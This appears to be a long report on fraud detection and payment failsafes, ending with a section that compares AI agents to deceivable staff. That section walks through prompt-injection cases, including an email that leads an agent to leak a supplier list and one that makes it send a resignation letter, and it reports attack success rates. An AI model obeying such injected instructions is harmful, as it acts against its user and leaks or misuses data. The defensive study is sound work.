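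Axelsson's figures were assumptions, but a more recent measurement is worse than the example above. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large security operations centre, a team that reviews alerts, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks.

His worry about staff also has some experimental support. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people practised on sets of alarms where either 52% or 12% were real, then all judged a new set where 32% were real. Those who had practised with more real alarms caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

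An alert can also be correct but useless. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes real attacks from attempts and from benign triggers. In a benign trigger, a rule correctly detects something the organisation has decided to tolerate, such as an old program it still needs.

### Combining signals and narrowing the search

One remedy is to alert someone only when two detectors flag the same event. If the second detector is as good as the first and their errors are independent, the company gets about ten true alerts a day and one false one. But a director working late from a hotel abroad may trigger both an "unusual time" and an "unusual place" alert for the same innocent reason. If a tenth of the first detector's false alerts also set off the second, 100 false alerts remain each day, and only about 9% of alerts are real.

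Risk-based alerting gives each alert a score that depends partly on what else has happened to the same person or computer. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day may mean that an intruder is stealing files.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked eight sets of alerts using scores that combined the severity of each alert with how many others occurred nearby, how varied and rare they were, and whether they came at regular intervals. On average, the combined score ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for random order. With 1,000 false alerts in a day, a real one would therefore have about 80 false ones ahead of it on average, instead of 280 with severity alone.

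This is a large improvement, but the alerts came from one company network and four test environments, and the company's data included a simulated attack. Roelofs (2024) reports an even better result from an organisation with more than 50,000 employees. A model that combined weak alerts found all 592 attacks with two false positives, although such a test can count only attacks somebody has already identified.

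The other remedy is to monitor fewer events. Suppose 200 of the million daily events are sensitive actions, such as payments, password resets and changes to bank details, and five of the ten malicious events are among them. Even if the false-positive rate for these actions is 5%, fifty times higher than before, the detector produces about five true alerts and ten false ones. Staff can review 15 alerts properly, but the company will need other controls for the five malicious events outside this group. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in network monitoring, where broad rules are believed to catch more attacks but also create much more work.

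A narrow rule is particularly useful against deception, because a deceived clerk's behaviour looks normal. For example, the system can hold any payment to an account number that changed in the past 60 days if the audit trail has no record of a call to the supplier. That rule would have caught the chair fraud before the money was sent.

### Decoy accounts and files

A decoy is an account, file or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost any use of it deserves attention. For example, a firm might create a file called "Supplier bank logins" containing a username and password that open nothing. If someone tries them, the security team gets an alert.

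Decoys work against intruders who explore internal systems, but not against a criminal who emails one false invoice and waits to be paid. The Twitter hackers of 2020 searched internal systems to find out who had access to the account tools, and a decoy page listing people with that access might have revealed the hackers.

In 1987, Cliff Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in California, set up a decoy for an intruder by filling an account with invented documents about a military project. The intruder stayed connected long enough for investigators to trace him. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Stoll also attached a printer to a networked computer to produce a log that nobody could erase remotely.

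Backup and search programs may open every file, including decoys, so the alert has to exclude them. Decoy credentials must give no real access. Few people should know which records are decoys, and the list should not be in a folder that an intruder in the administrator's account could open.

### Reconciliation and surprise audits

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same transactions and explaining any differences. Firms commonly compare their own list of payments with the bank's statement. This finds a payment that an employee left out of the accounts, but it would not find the chair fraud. Both records show £6,000 going to the same account number because both come from the same false instruction.

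The second record has to come from a source the deception did not affect. The chair company's accounts, for example, would show the invoice as unpaid while the firm's showed it as paid. The firm could ask its suppliers each month for a list of unpaid invoices, though not by email alone. It could also compare the account numbers in its supplier file with those in the signed contracts, and call the supplier about any that differ.

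A surprise audit gives staff no chance to tidy the records first. An auditor might pick some of the past year's changes to bank details and call those suppliers, using numbers from the contracts. Suppose a firm makes 20 changes a month, or 240 a year, and staff skipped the verification call for 12 of them. A random sample of 20 changes has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 12, and a sample of 40 about an 89% chance. The audit therefore has a good chance of revealing skipped calls even if no criminal has exploited them yet.

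### How employers discover fraud, and how long it lasts

The largest study of how organisations discover fraud is the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each examiner reported the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

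| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

All of these cases involved employees who deliberately misused their employer's money or property, and only 11% involved no concealment. In 7%, someone had forced or altered a reconciliation, which is a good reason not to let the person who makes payments reconcile them. A deceived clerk doesn't hide the payment, and an unpaid supplier will usually complain within weeks, so the 12-month figure is a poor guide to how long a fraud like the one over the chairs would last.

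The finding about tips probably applies to social engineering. Employees supplied 55% of tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. A supplier who calls to ask about an unpaid invoice may be reporting a fraud without knowing it. If the firm's records show that invoice as paid, whoever answers should alert the security team at once, as they would for a phishing email.

It is much harder to tell which controls work. Organisations that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and a median duration of eight months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months for those that didn't. However, these organisations may also be better run in other ways. Organisations with a code of conduct had half the median loss of those without one, and a written code is unlikely to have caused a difference that large by itself. ACFE accurately describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, but it also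 labels some of them "most effective", which its data can't show.

The ranking of controls also changes between editions. The Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre, an Australian government body, summarised an earlier edition in which hotlines and audits of financial statements were among four controls associated with at least 50% reductions in both loss and duration. In the 2026 edition, both were associated with 33% lower losses, while frauds were 29% shorter with hotlines and 20% shorter with audits of financial statements. Surprise audits and data monitoring did well in both editions. They are reasonable choices, but more because of how they work than because of these comparisons.

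Different detection methods may also find different frauds. Missing cash can show up in a reconciliation, but a bribe paid from outside may never appear in the firm's accounts, so a firm with more reconciliations would not necessarily have discovered the bribe four months sooner.

### Privacy and the cost of monitoring staff

An employer that recorded everything on the screens of 500 staff for seven and a half hours a day would produce 3,750 hours of video daily, which nobody would watch. The video would also capture messages to doctors and union representatives. Even an ordinary sign-in log can contain passwords, because people sometimes type them into the username box. *AU-3*, from the security vendor UpGuard, also warns that audit trails of what users type can expose personal information.

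The law may limit monitoring too. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The Romanian courts had not properly established whether the company had warned him about the monitoring beforehand.

A firm can avoid much of this by recording a few risky actions in detail, such as changes to bank details, instead of keeping general records of what people do all day. It should tell staff what it records, restrict who can search for a named employee, and log those searches.

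Deleting records early protects privacy but can ruin an investigation. About two-thirds of the frauds in ACFE's study lasted more than six months, so deleting payment logs after six months would have erased the earliest records of most of them. A firm could keep payment records for several years and delete general browsing logs much sooner.

Managers should also avoid using the fraud log to measure productivity. If clerks learn that the firm times their work on each invoice, they will have a reason to skip the call to the supplier.

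## Delays, limits and recovery after a deception succeeds

In the chair fraud, two weeks passed before the real supplier asked for its £6,000. Better alerts might have cut that to three days, but a criminal can still do a lot in that time. Failsafes limit the damage in the meantime, and they work even when the clerk, the approver and the finance director all believe the lie.

### Defaults, caps and holds

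Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default, and the same rule suits payments. Suppose a firm phones a supplier to confirm a new account number and leaves a message. If nobody rings back within two days, the system should cancel the payment instead of treating silence as agreement.

A cap can limit the size of one payment or the total over a period, and a firm needs both kinds. After the access review, the payments clerk can pay at most £10,000 at a time, but without a daily cap a criminal with her account could make fifty payments in an afternoon.

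A hold delays a payment so that somebody can still cancel it. Holding every payment would annoy suppliers, so it makes sense to hold only those to new or recently changed accounts. If the hold covers just the first payment, a criminal can send an invoice for £40, wait for the money to arrive and then send one for £80,000. The hold should apply to every payment to a new or changed account until someone has confirmed the account number with the supplier by phone.

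Permission changes need a waiting period as well. If an administrator can raise the clerk's limit at 9:00 and she can use it at 9:01, the limit won't stop a criminal who deceives the administrator. Delaying the new limit until the next working day, and notifying the finance director straight away, gives him time to object.

For files, the equivalent of a hold is reversible deletion. The system might keep deleted files for 30 days in a store that ordinary users can't empty, so the firm can recover them if it notices the loss in that time. An intruder with an administrator's account may destroy that store too, so the firm also needs backups that the account can't reach. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) recommends keeping them off-site or offline, encrypted and impossible to alter or delete. Staff should practise restoring the backups so that they can find any gaps before an emergency. Backups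 can't undo disclosure, because a criminal who copied the payroll file still has that copy after the firm restores the original.

### How much a criminal can take before someone stops him

Together, a cap and a hold put an upper bound on exposure:

exposure ≤ daily cap × (days until detection − days of hold)

If the hold on payments lasts at least as long as detection takes, exposure is zero. Detection time here runs until somebody stops the payments, which may be hours after the first suspicion.

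Suppose the example firm's euro account has a cap of €100,000 a day and a one-day hold, and the firm takes three days to detect a fraud. A deceived clerk enters a €100,000 payment on Monday morning, and again on Tuesday and Wednesday. Monday's payment leaves on Tuesday and Tuesday's on Wednesday. Early on Thursday the firm discovers the fraud and cancels Wednesday's payment before it leaves. The loss is at most €100,000 × (3 − 1) = €200,000.

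This bound holds only if the deceived clerk cannot raise the cap or shorten the hold, and the firm can cancel payments while it holds them. The cap also has to cover every way of sending money, including company cards, and everyone the same lie might reach. If three clerks each have their own cap of €100,000 and all believe the email, the bound rises to €600,000. If the cap resets at midnight, a criminal can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this. The bound should then count part days as whole ones, since a criminal can spend a full day's allowance at once.

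Detecting the fraud a day sooner saves as much as holding payments a day longer, and it doesn't delay genuine payments. In the chair fraud, a one-day hold would have expired long before the supplier complained. A hold is more useful if it sets off a check, such as texting the supplier's phone number on file about the pending payment.

A firm can't hold or cancel the reading of a record, so the maximum number of confidential records an intruder can read is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until detection. If the system lets a payroll clerk open 40 staff records a day, an intruder using her account for three days can read at most 120 of the firm's 500.

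### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves tried to take $951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million.

The theft began with phishing. According to a US Justice Department affidavit, the bank's employees received emails from a supposed job applicant in January 2015, and at least three of its computers tried to download the "résumé". A year later the intruders reached the bank's system for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders. Orders sent from that system looked authentic in New York.

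The timeline below draws on a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. Its account of events in Manila comes from the Inquirer's *Timeline* and from internal documents of the receiving bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), as described in Toh's *Bangladesh Officials Head to Manila to Seek Recovery of Bank Heist Money* (2016).

| Local time | What happened | Who was away |
|---|---|---|
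| Thursday 4 February, 9:55 am, New York | The first of 35 false orders reaches the New York Fed | Most Bangladesh Bank staff, on the evening before their weekend |
| Thursday, end of the day, New York | The Fed sends a query about 12 of the orders | Dhaka, where it is nearly 4 am on Friday |
| Friday 5 February, 6:27 pm, Manila | RCBC freezes the receiving accounts, but lifts the freeze by about 7:30 pm | Nobody |
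| Saturday 6 February, 12:30 pm, Dhaka | Staff discover the fraud, then email, phone and fax the Fed | The Fed, for its own weekend |
| Monday 8 February, Dhaka | Staff send stop requests to New York and Manila | RCBC, for Chinese New Year |
| Tuesday 9 February, Manila | RCBC receives the requests by 9:15 am. Its branch pays out $58.15 million between 10:24 and 11:35 | Nobody |

The thieves had also disabled the printer in Dhaka that printed incoming SWIFT messages. The official on duty that Friday assumed it was an ordinary fault and went home.

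### What stopped the other $870 million

At first all 35 orders failed a formatting check, because they did not name the intermediary banks that would pass the money on. The thieves corrected them and sent them again, and this time five went through automatically. (The New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2022), which summarises the bank's own allegations, gives slightly different counts.)

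One of the five was for $20 million to an account in Sri Lanka. The receiving bank there stopped it, which Das and Spicer attribute to a spelling error in the order. Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016), an early report, credited the misspelling with much more, but the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million, seem to have failed because the word "Jupiter" led the Fed to examine the orders more closely. RCBC's branch was in Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called this a "total fluke".

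Sanctions screening was designed to stop payments to sanctioned companies, and it helped against this theft only because of a street name. The misspelling was also luck, although somebody in Sri Lanka had to act on it. The Fed had no system for spotting fraud in real time, and usually looked for odd patterns the next day. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none had gone to an individual. All four payments that reached Manila were to individuals, so a simple rule to hold first payments to individuals would have caught them.

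A 48-hour hold would have expired before the bank's urgent SWIFT message reached the Fed, even though staff in Dhaka discovered the fraud about 40 hours after the first order. The email address and phone numbers they found for the Fed worked only on weekdays, and the message did not go out until about 1 am on Monday, New York time. A hold of two New York working days would have lasted until Monday morning, when Fed staff arrived at 7:30 and found the message. According to Das and Spicer's source, the Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders. With such a hotline, the 48-hour hold could have worked too.

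RCBC officials imposed a freeze on Friday evening because the transactions looked suspicious. The bank lifted it after the branch manager assured her superiors that the transactions were legitimate. At least $58 million was still there on Tuesday, so keeping the freeze in place over the long weekend would have saved most of the money.

Even on Tuesday there was still some time to stop the money. RCBC's head office sent its branch four emails between 10:59 and 11:30 asking it to recall or freeze the funds. According to a former senator who led an inquiry, only $15.2 million had left before 11:19, so about $43 million left in the next 16 minutes.

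RCBC blamed the form of the stop requests. The Inquirer's *RCBC heaps blame on Bangladesh, bank manager for laundering fiasco* reports that the bank's legal chief told the Philippine Senate they were normal-priority, free-format messages among 790 waiting after the holiday. According to The Independent (Bangladesh), she said the bank could have reacted promptly to an MT192, the standard code for a cancellation. This is a weak excuse for the withdrawals after 10:59, when head office had clearly understood the requests, but it is a good reason for a firm to find out in advance what form of stop request its bank will act on.

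In November 2026, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported that about $15 million had come back from the Philippines and $66.4 million was still missing. Police investigators in Dhaka had just missed the deadline for their report for the hundredth time.

### Recalling a payment

To recall a payment, the victim asks its own bank to contact the receiving bank, which can freeze any money still in the account. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to request a hold harmless letter or letter of indemnity at the same time. The letter protects the receiving bank if the recall is a mistake, so the bank has less reason to hesitate.

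The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, speeds this up by sending the details to a known contact at the receiving bank. If the money has already moved on, the team can also ask for freezes at the next bank. These are its results for 2025, with the stolen sum and the percentage for international cases worked out by subtraction:

| Destination of the money | Incidents | Stolen | Frozen | Share frozen |
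|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

A typical victim's chances are probably worse than 58%, because the team acts only on complaints that meet its criteria. For example, the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* requires a complete complaint above certain thresholds. Frozen money also doesn't always return to the victim. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, handles the international requests. Since 2015 its programme has helped to stop $1.8 billion and recover just over $1 billion. From January 2025 to April 2026 it helped to stop $268.2 million and recover $157.3 million, or 59%, though more may still be recovered. If that rate applied to the FBI's international cases, victims would get back roughly 30% of what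 they lost.

Speed matters a great deal, but neither FinCEN nor the FBI publishes success rates by the hour. FinCEN says recovery is most likely to succeed if law enforcement hears within 72 hours of the transfer. According to ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), the FBI's international process in 2019 covered only transfers of at least $50,000 made in the previous 72 hours, and the victim's bank had to have started a SWIFT recall. A criminal can empty an account in minutes, so a firm may have far less than 72 hours to act.

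A report to the authorities can also work after a private request has failed. The house buyers who wired over $449,000 in August 2025 told their bank when they discovered the fraud, and their attorneys tried unsuccessfully to contact the receiving bank. After the FBI's team asked for a freeze, the receiving bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

### The first hours after a report

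Suppose a clerk tells the security team one afternoon that she paid €80,000 into a new bank account that morning and also typed her password into a page she now distrusts. Two people should respond, so that one can try to recover the money while the other secures her login.

1. **Freeze.** The first person cancels any held payments to that account and blocks new ones. The second suspends the clerk's sign-in and her payment rights.
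2. **Revoke sessions.** The second person ends every session and cancels anything else the intruder could still use to get in, as after any account takeover.
3. **Recall.** Meanwhile the first person phones the bank's fraud line, on a number the firm already has, and asks for a recall. He then reports the crime to the police, or to the FBI's complaint centre in the United States. FinCEN needs both parties' account names and numbers, their banks and countries, the date, currency and amount, and a summary of the fraud. A firm can prepare a form with its own details filled in.
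4. **Preserve records.** Someone saves the original email with its technical headers before deleting it from other inboxes, and copies the relevant logs. Nobody should wipe the clerk's laptop yet.
5. **Warn others.** The team tells other payment staff what the false request looked like, and phones the supplier, whose mailbox the criminal may still control.

The responders should speak by phone or in person, because a criminal with access to the clerk's email could read their plans. All this depends on the clerk feeling safe enough to report her mistake at 2:10 instead of waiting until Friday.

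Before reconnecting anything, the team has to find out when the intruder first got in. At Bangladesh Bank, investigators found a backdoor from March 2015, eleven months before the theft. Restoring an affected computer from a backup made after that March might have restored the backdoor too.

A firm should rehearse all of this at an awkward time, such as a Saturday evening. The drill should include a call to the bank to check that the number works and that the person on duty is authorised to request a recall.

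### What failsafes cost

A cap of €100,000 a day would stop the firm from paying its staff. If 500 employees earn €3,000 a month each, the monthly payroll is €1.5 million. The firm could give payroll a separate limit that applies only to employees' accounts that haven't changed in 30 days. For a large invoice, two people could raise the cap in advance for a single payment to an account they have already confirmed.

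Payment holds cost little in interest but can delay work. A new supplier may refuse to send a replacement part until the money arrives, and a day's lost production could cost more than the part. The firm can reduce these delays by confirming a supplier's account when it signs the contract, so that the hold ends before the first invoice is due.

People will still ask for exceptions, and most of them will be honest. If staff release one held payment in ten early, the hold may stop far fewer than 90% of frauds, because a criminal will nearly always ask for early release. The RCBC case suggests that nobody involved in a transaction should be able to lift the freeze, and that whoever does lift it should need documents, not just a colleague's assurance.

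Attackers can also trigger freezes. Someone could phone on payday, pretend to be the payroll manager and report that her account has been hacked. An attacker could also get a clerk's account suspended, then ring her, pretending to be from IT, and offer to restore it in exchange for her recovery code. The firm should keep freezes narrow, covering one account or payee where possible, and have someone call the account holder on the number on file within the hour. It also needs a second person who can run payroll.

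Freezing should remain easy despite these problems. If a false alarm costs €5,000 in lost work and a justified freeze saves €100,000 on average, freezing saves money overall as long as more than one report in 21 is real.

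## AI agents compared with staff who can be deceived

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or making payments. Firms are starting to give agents work that clerks used to do, including reading messages from strangers. Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI system reads, to make the system do something its user did not ask for.

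Suppose the purchasing officer at the 500-person firm asks her agent to summarise the morning's email.

1. The agent's software fetches 30 unread emails and adds their text to her request.
2. One email, supposedly from a consultant, describes a routine supplier review. It adds that the assistant handling this mailbox should send him the current supplier list.
3. The language model that runs the agent produces the next step. If the injection fails, that step is a summary saying that a consultant has asked for the list. If it works, the step is a command to email him the list.
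4. The software carries out the command, because the officer has given the agent access to her files and mailbox.

The officer may still get a good summary and notice nothing. An attack can also do more than leak a list. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI planted an email containing instructions to resign. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

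OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) reported that attackers had not yet made significant use of the technique. This seems to be changing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to tools and data. Of the suspicious MCP servers it found, 22% contained prompt injection or a related trick. This is evidence that attackers are trying, but it does not show how often agents comply.

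### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

In early prompt injections, an attacker might edit a Wikipedia article to include a direct order to any AI system that read it, and models often obeyed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

Its main example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email claims to follow up on a meeting about a restructuring and lists tasks such as finalising job descriptions and coordinating with the finance department. Another task involves an employee's name and address. The email says the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to handle these details and should submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

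A human fraudster could have written most of that email, which uses routine and borrowed authority to make one odd request look ordinary. The 50% figure applies to a single prompt, in which the user told ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about the new employee process. That prompt made the email look relevant, so the figure is not a general failure rate.

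OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to her and some may threaten her. Her employer gives her rules but expects that somebody will eventually mislead her, so its systems limit the refunds she can give and flag likely phishing. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position should have, and to apply the same controls to the agent. It doubts that filters can catch a well-written prompt injection, because they would have to recognise a lie, often without context.

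The comparison works well when a trusted employee or agent reads outsiders' messages and has authority worth misusing. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, only a way to get the employee or agent to use their permissions for him, as in the confused deputy problem. An agent that can only display a summary is more like an intern with no payment rights, since an injection can make the summary misleading but can't make the agent send anything.

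### One stream of text

A clerk may believe a false email, but she knows that it is an email and that her manager didn't write it. Language models don't have this distinction built in. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this matters in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so the database never runs the contents. A language model, however, receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, a recruiter may ask a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to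 approve the candidate. Nothing in the model's design marks the recruiter's words as instructions to follow and the CV as material to assess.

Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or put markers around outside content. David C thinks these measures only reduce the risk, because they add a distinction that language models inherently lack. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

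Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further than the NCSC and says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although defences against specific cases are getting much better. The NCSC's wording is safer. Both views concern models that read everything as one stream, and a different design might keep instructions separate from other text.

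In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, argues that this comparison is misleading because scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw. People can learn to avoid scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. In the article's view, the comparison therefore shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes the failures sound acceptable.

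The Decoder is right about the cause, and it has a point about responsibility. OpenAI's December post advised users to limit what the agent could log in to, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Users who do all this still cannot fix the model. However, in its later customer-service comparison, OpenAI places responsibility on whoever designs the system, as The Decoder wants.

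The argument about training people seems weaker when applied to AI agents. Phishing training at UC San Diego Health lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. In 2026, Anthropic cut the success rate of one set of attacks on browser agents from 31.5% to 3.7% between two successive models. The two tests measure different things, but developers seem able to change a model's behaviour far more than a training course changes an employee's.

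### Copies, speed and sanctions

Employees differ in experience and mood, so an email that fools one may make another suspicious enough to report it. If the firm gives all 500 employees the same agent, every copy has the same underlying weaknesses, although copies may respond differently because their output is partly random and they see different mailboxes. Anthropic warns that a single injection in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to choose a target. This is a common-cause failure, as when two approvers read the same screen, but on a much larger scale.

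Using several companies' models would help only partly, because some attacks work on many of them. One benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that its builders selected because they work across models. However, a developer can fix every copy of an agent at once, which no employer can do with staff. After finding a new class of attack in its tests, OpenAI retrained its browser agent and gave the new version to all its users.

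Agents also act faster than people can respond. In the phishing studies, a colleague's first report arrived within about five minutes at best, whereas an agent can read an email and send a file in seconds. OpenAI also found longer attacks that steered an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

A clerk who skips the call to a supplier risks losing her job, a deterrent that does not apply to an AI agent. Like audit trails, this deterrent matters little when the worker believes the request, but it matters more for shortcuts, such as recording a call that nobody made. An agent also has no career for an angry director to threaten, although a message imitating one may still affect what the agent does.

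### What repeated attempts can achieve

A criminal who phoned the same help desk a thousand times would attract attention, and each call would take him several minutes. Software can produce a thousand versions of an injection for very little. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
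|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attack success rate that sounds negligible for one email can be unacceptable for an agent that reads whatever anyone sends. But real attempts are not independent, so estimates of cumulative risk that assume they are can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an Anthropic model from 2025, tested by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic reports later results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a different Gray Swan benchmark.

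| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

One reason for the gap is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others, just as some phishing emails are more convincing than others. If an attack can work on only one task in ten, a thousand attempts on a randomly chosen task have at most a 10% chance of producing even one success. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 on graphical interfaces are an extreme example. Without extra safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, they would have been spread across about nine scenarios.

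Another reason is that many attempts are the same trick in different words. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Two automated attack tools found 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks against a small model. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tried three new attacks on both versions. In its worst result, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, while the other version failed on 11 in its worst result.

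The 40 tasks were known weak spots, and a difference of eight could be due to chance, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups the team tried. The researchers suspect that attack tools find something that works and keep rewording it. A vendor that says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks may therefore have tested it against only a few ideas.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn. OpenAI built an automated attacker that drafts an injection, runs it against a simulated agent, studies the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft. Outsiders can't see all of that reasoning, but they can still learn from failures. In tests, attackers who adjust their methods to the defence they face have defeated many published defences. Against the Waterloo team's own defence, standard attacks got through less than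 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a firm has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. David C likewise suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker still refining his method. Both points are fair for attacks on a live system. But if the firm uses a widely sold agent, a criminal can buy the same one and practise on it privately, which he can't do with a payments clerk. The firm might then see only the attack that works.

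### Measured success rates

The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, separates results by task, number of attempts and safeguards. These figures are for the model using extended thinking, in which it works through a problem before acting.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
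| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Using a graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes in 129 scenarios |

In the coding and graphical interface tests, the safeguard was a set of probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. The browsing test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The scenario counts matter because an attacker needs only one success. In coding without safeguards, fewer than six attempts in a thousand worked, but at least one succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The coding and interface tests were harsher than most real attacks because the attacking software had practised on the same scenarios.

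The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, but only when both safeguards were switched on. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, this result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Anthropic says the safeguards fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. That is a sensible design, but a test with no failures can't show that the safeguards fail independently.

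How often AI agents are deceived varies widely with the task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. On a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the latter rate to 57.1%.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. VentureBeat found that the big developers disclose injection results too differently for quick comparisons. A shared benchmark helps, and Anthropic reports results from one that Gray Swan built with several developers and British and American government testers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against Luna, another GPT-5.6 model. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others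 ran through public services that may have had some.

An outside test gives a less flattering result for Opus 5. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from a company that sells AI security, hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. With five attempts, the attack success rates included:

- Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4%
- GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%
- Claude Opus 5: 10.0%
- Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model: 10.0%
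- GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3%
- Grok 4.5: 91.4%

The margins of error are about two to seven percentage points, so the ranking of the middle three is unreliable. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and Anthropic has one in reporting strength. Still, Opus 5 failed five times as often in this test as on the Gray Swan benchmark, even with a third as many attempts. A firm choosing an agent should look for tests on tasks like its own.

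### Could models become harder to deceive than people?

OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model will resist social engineering better than a human agent, though it says such a model won't always be feasible or cost-effective to use. This expectation is worth taking seriously because an AI agent doesn't get tired at the end of the quarter or lose patience when checking every email against the contract. Developers can also search for its weaknesses day and night and correct them in every copy. Successive models have improved much faster than staff did in any of the studies.

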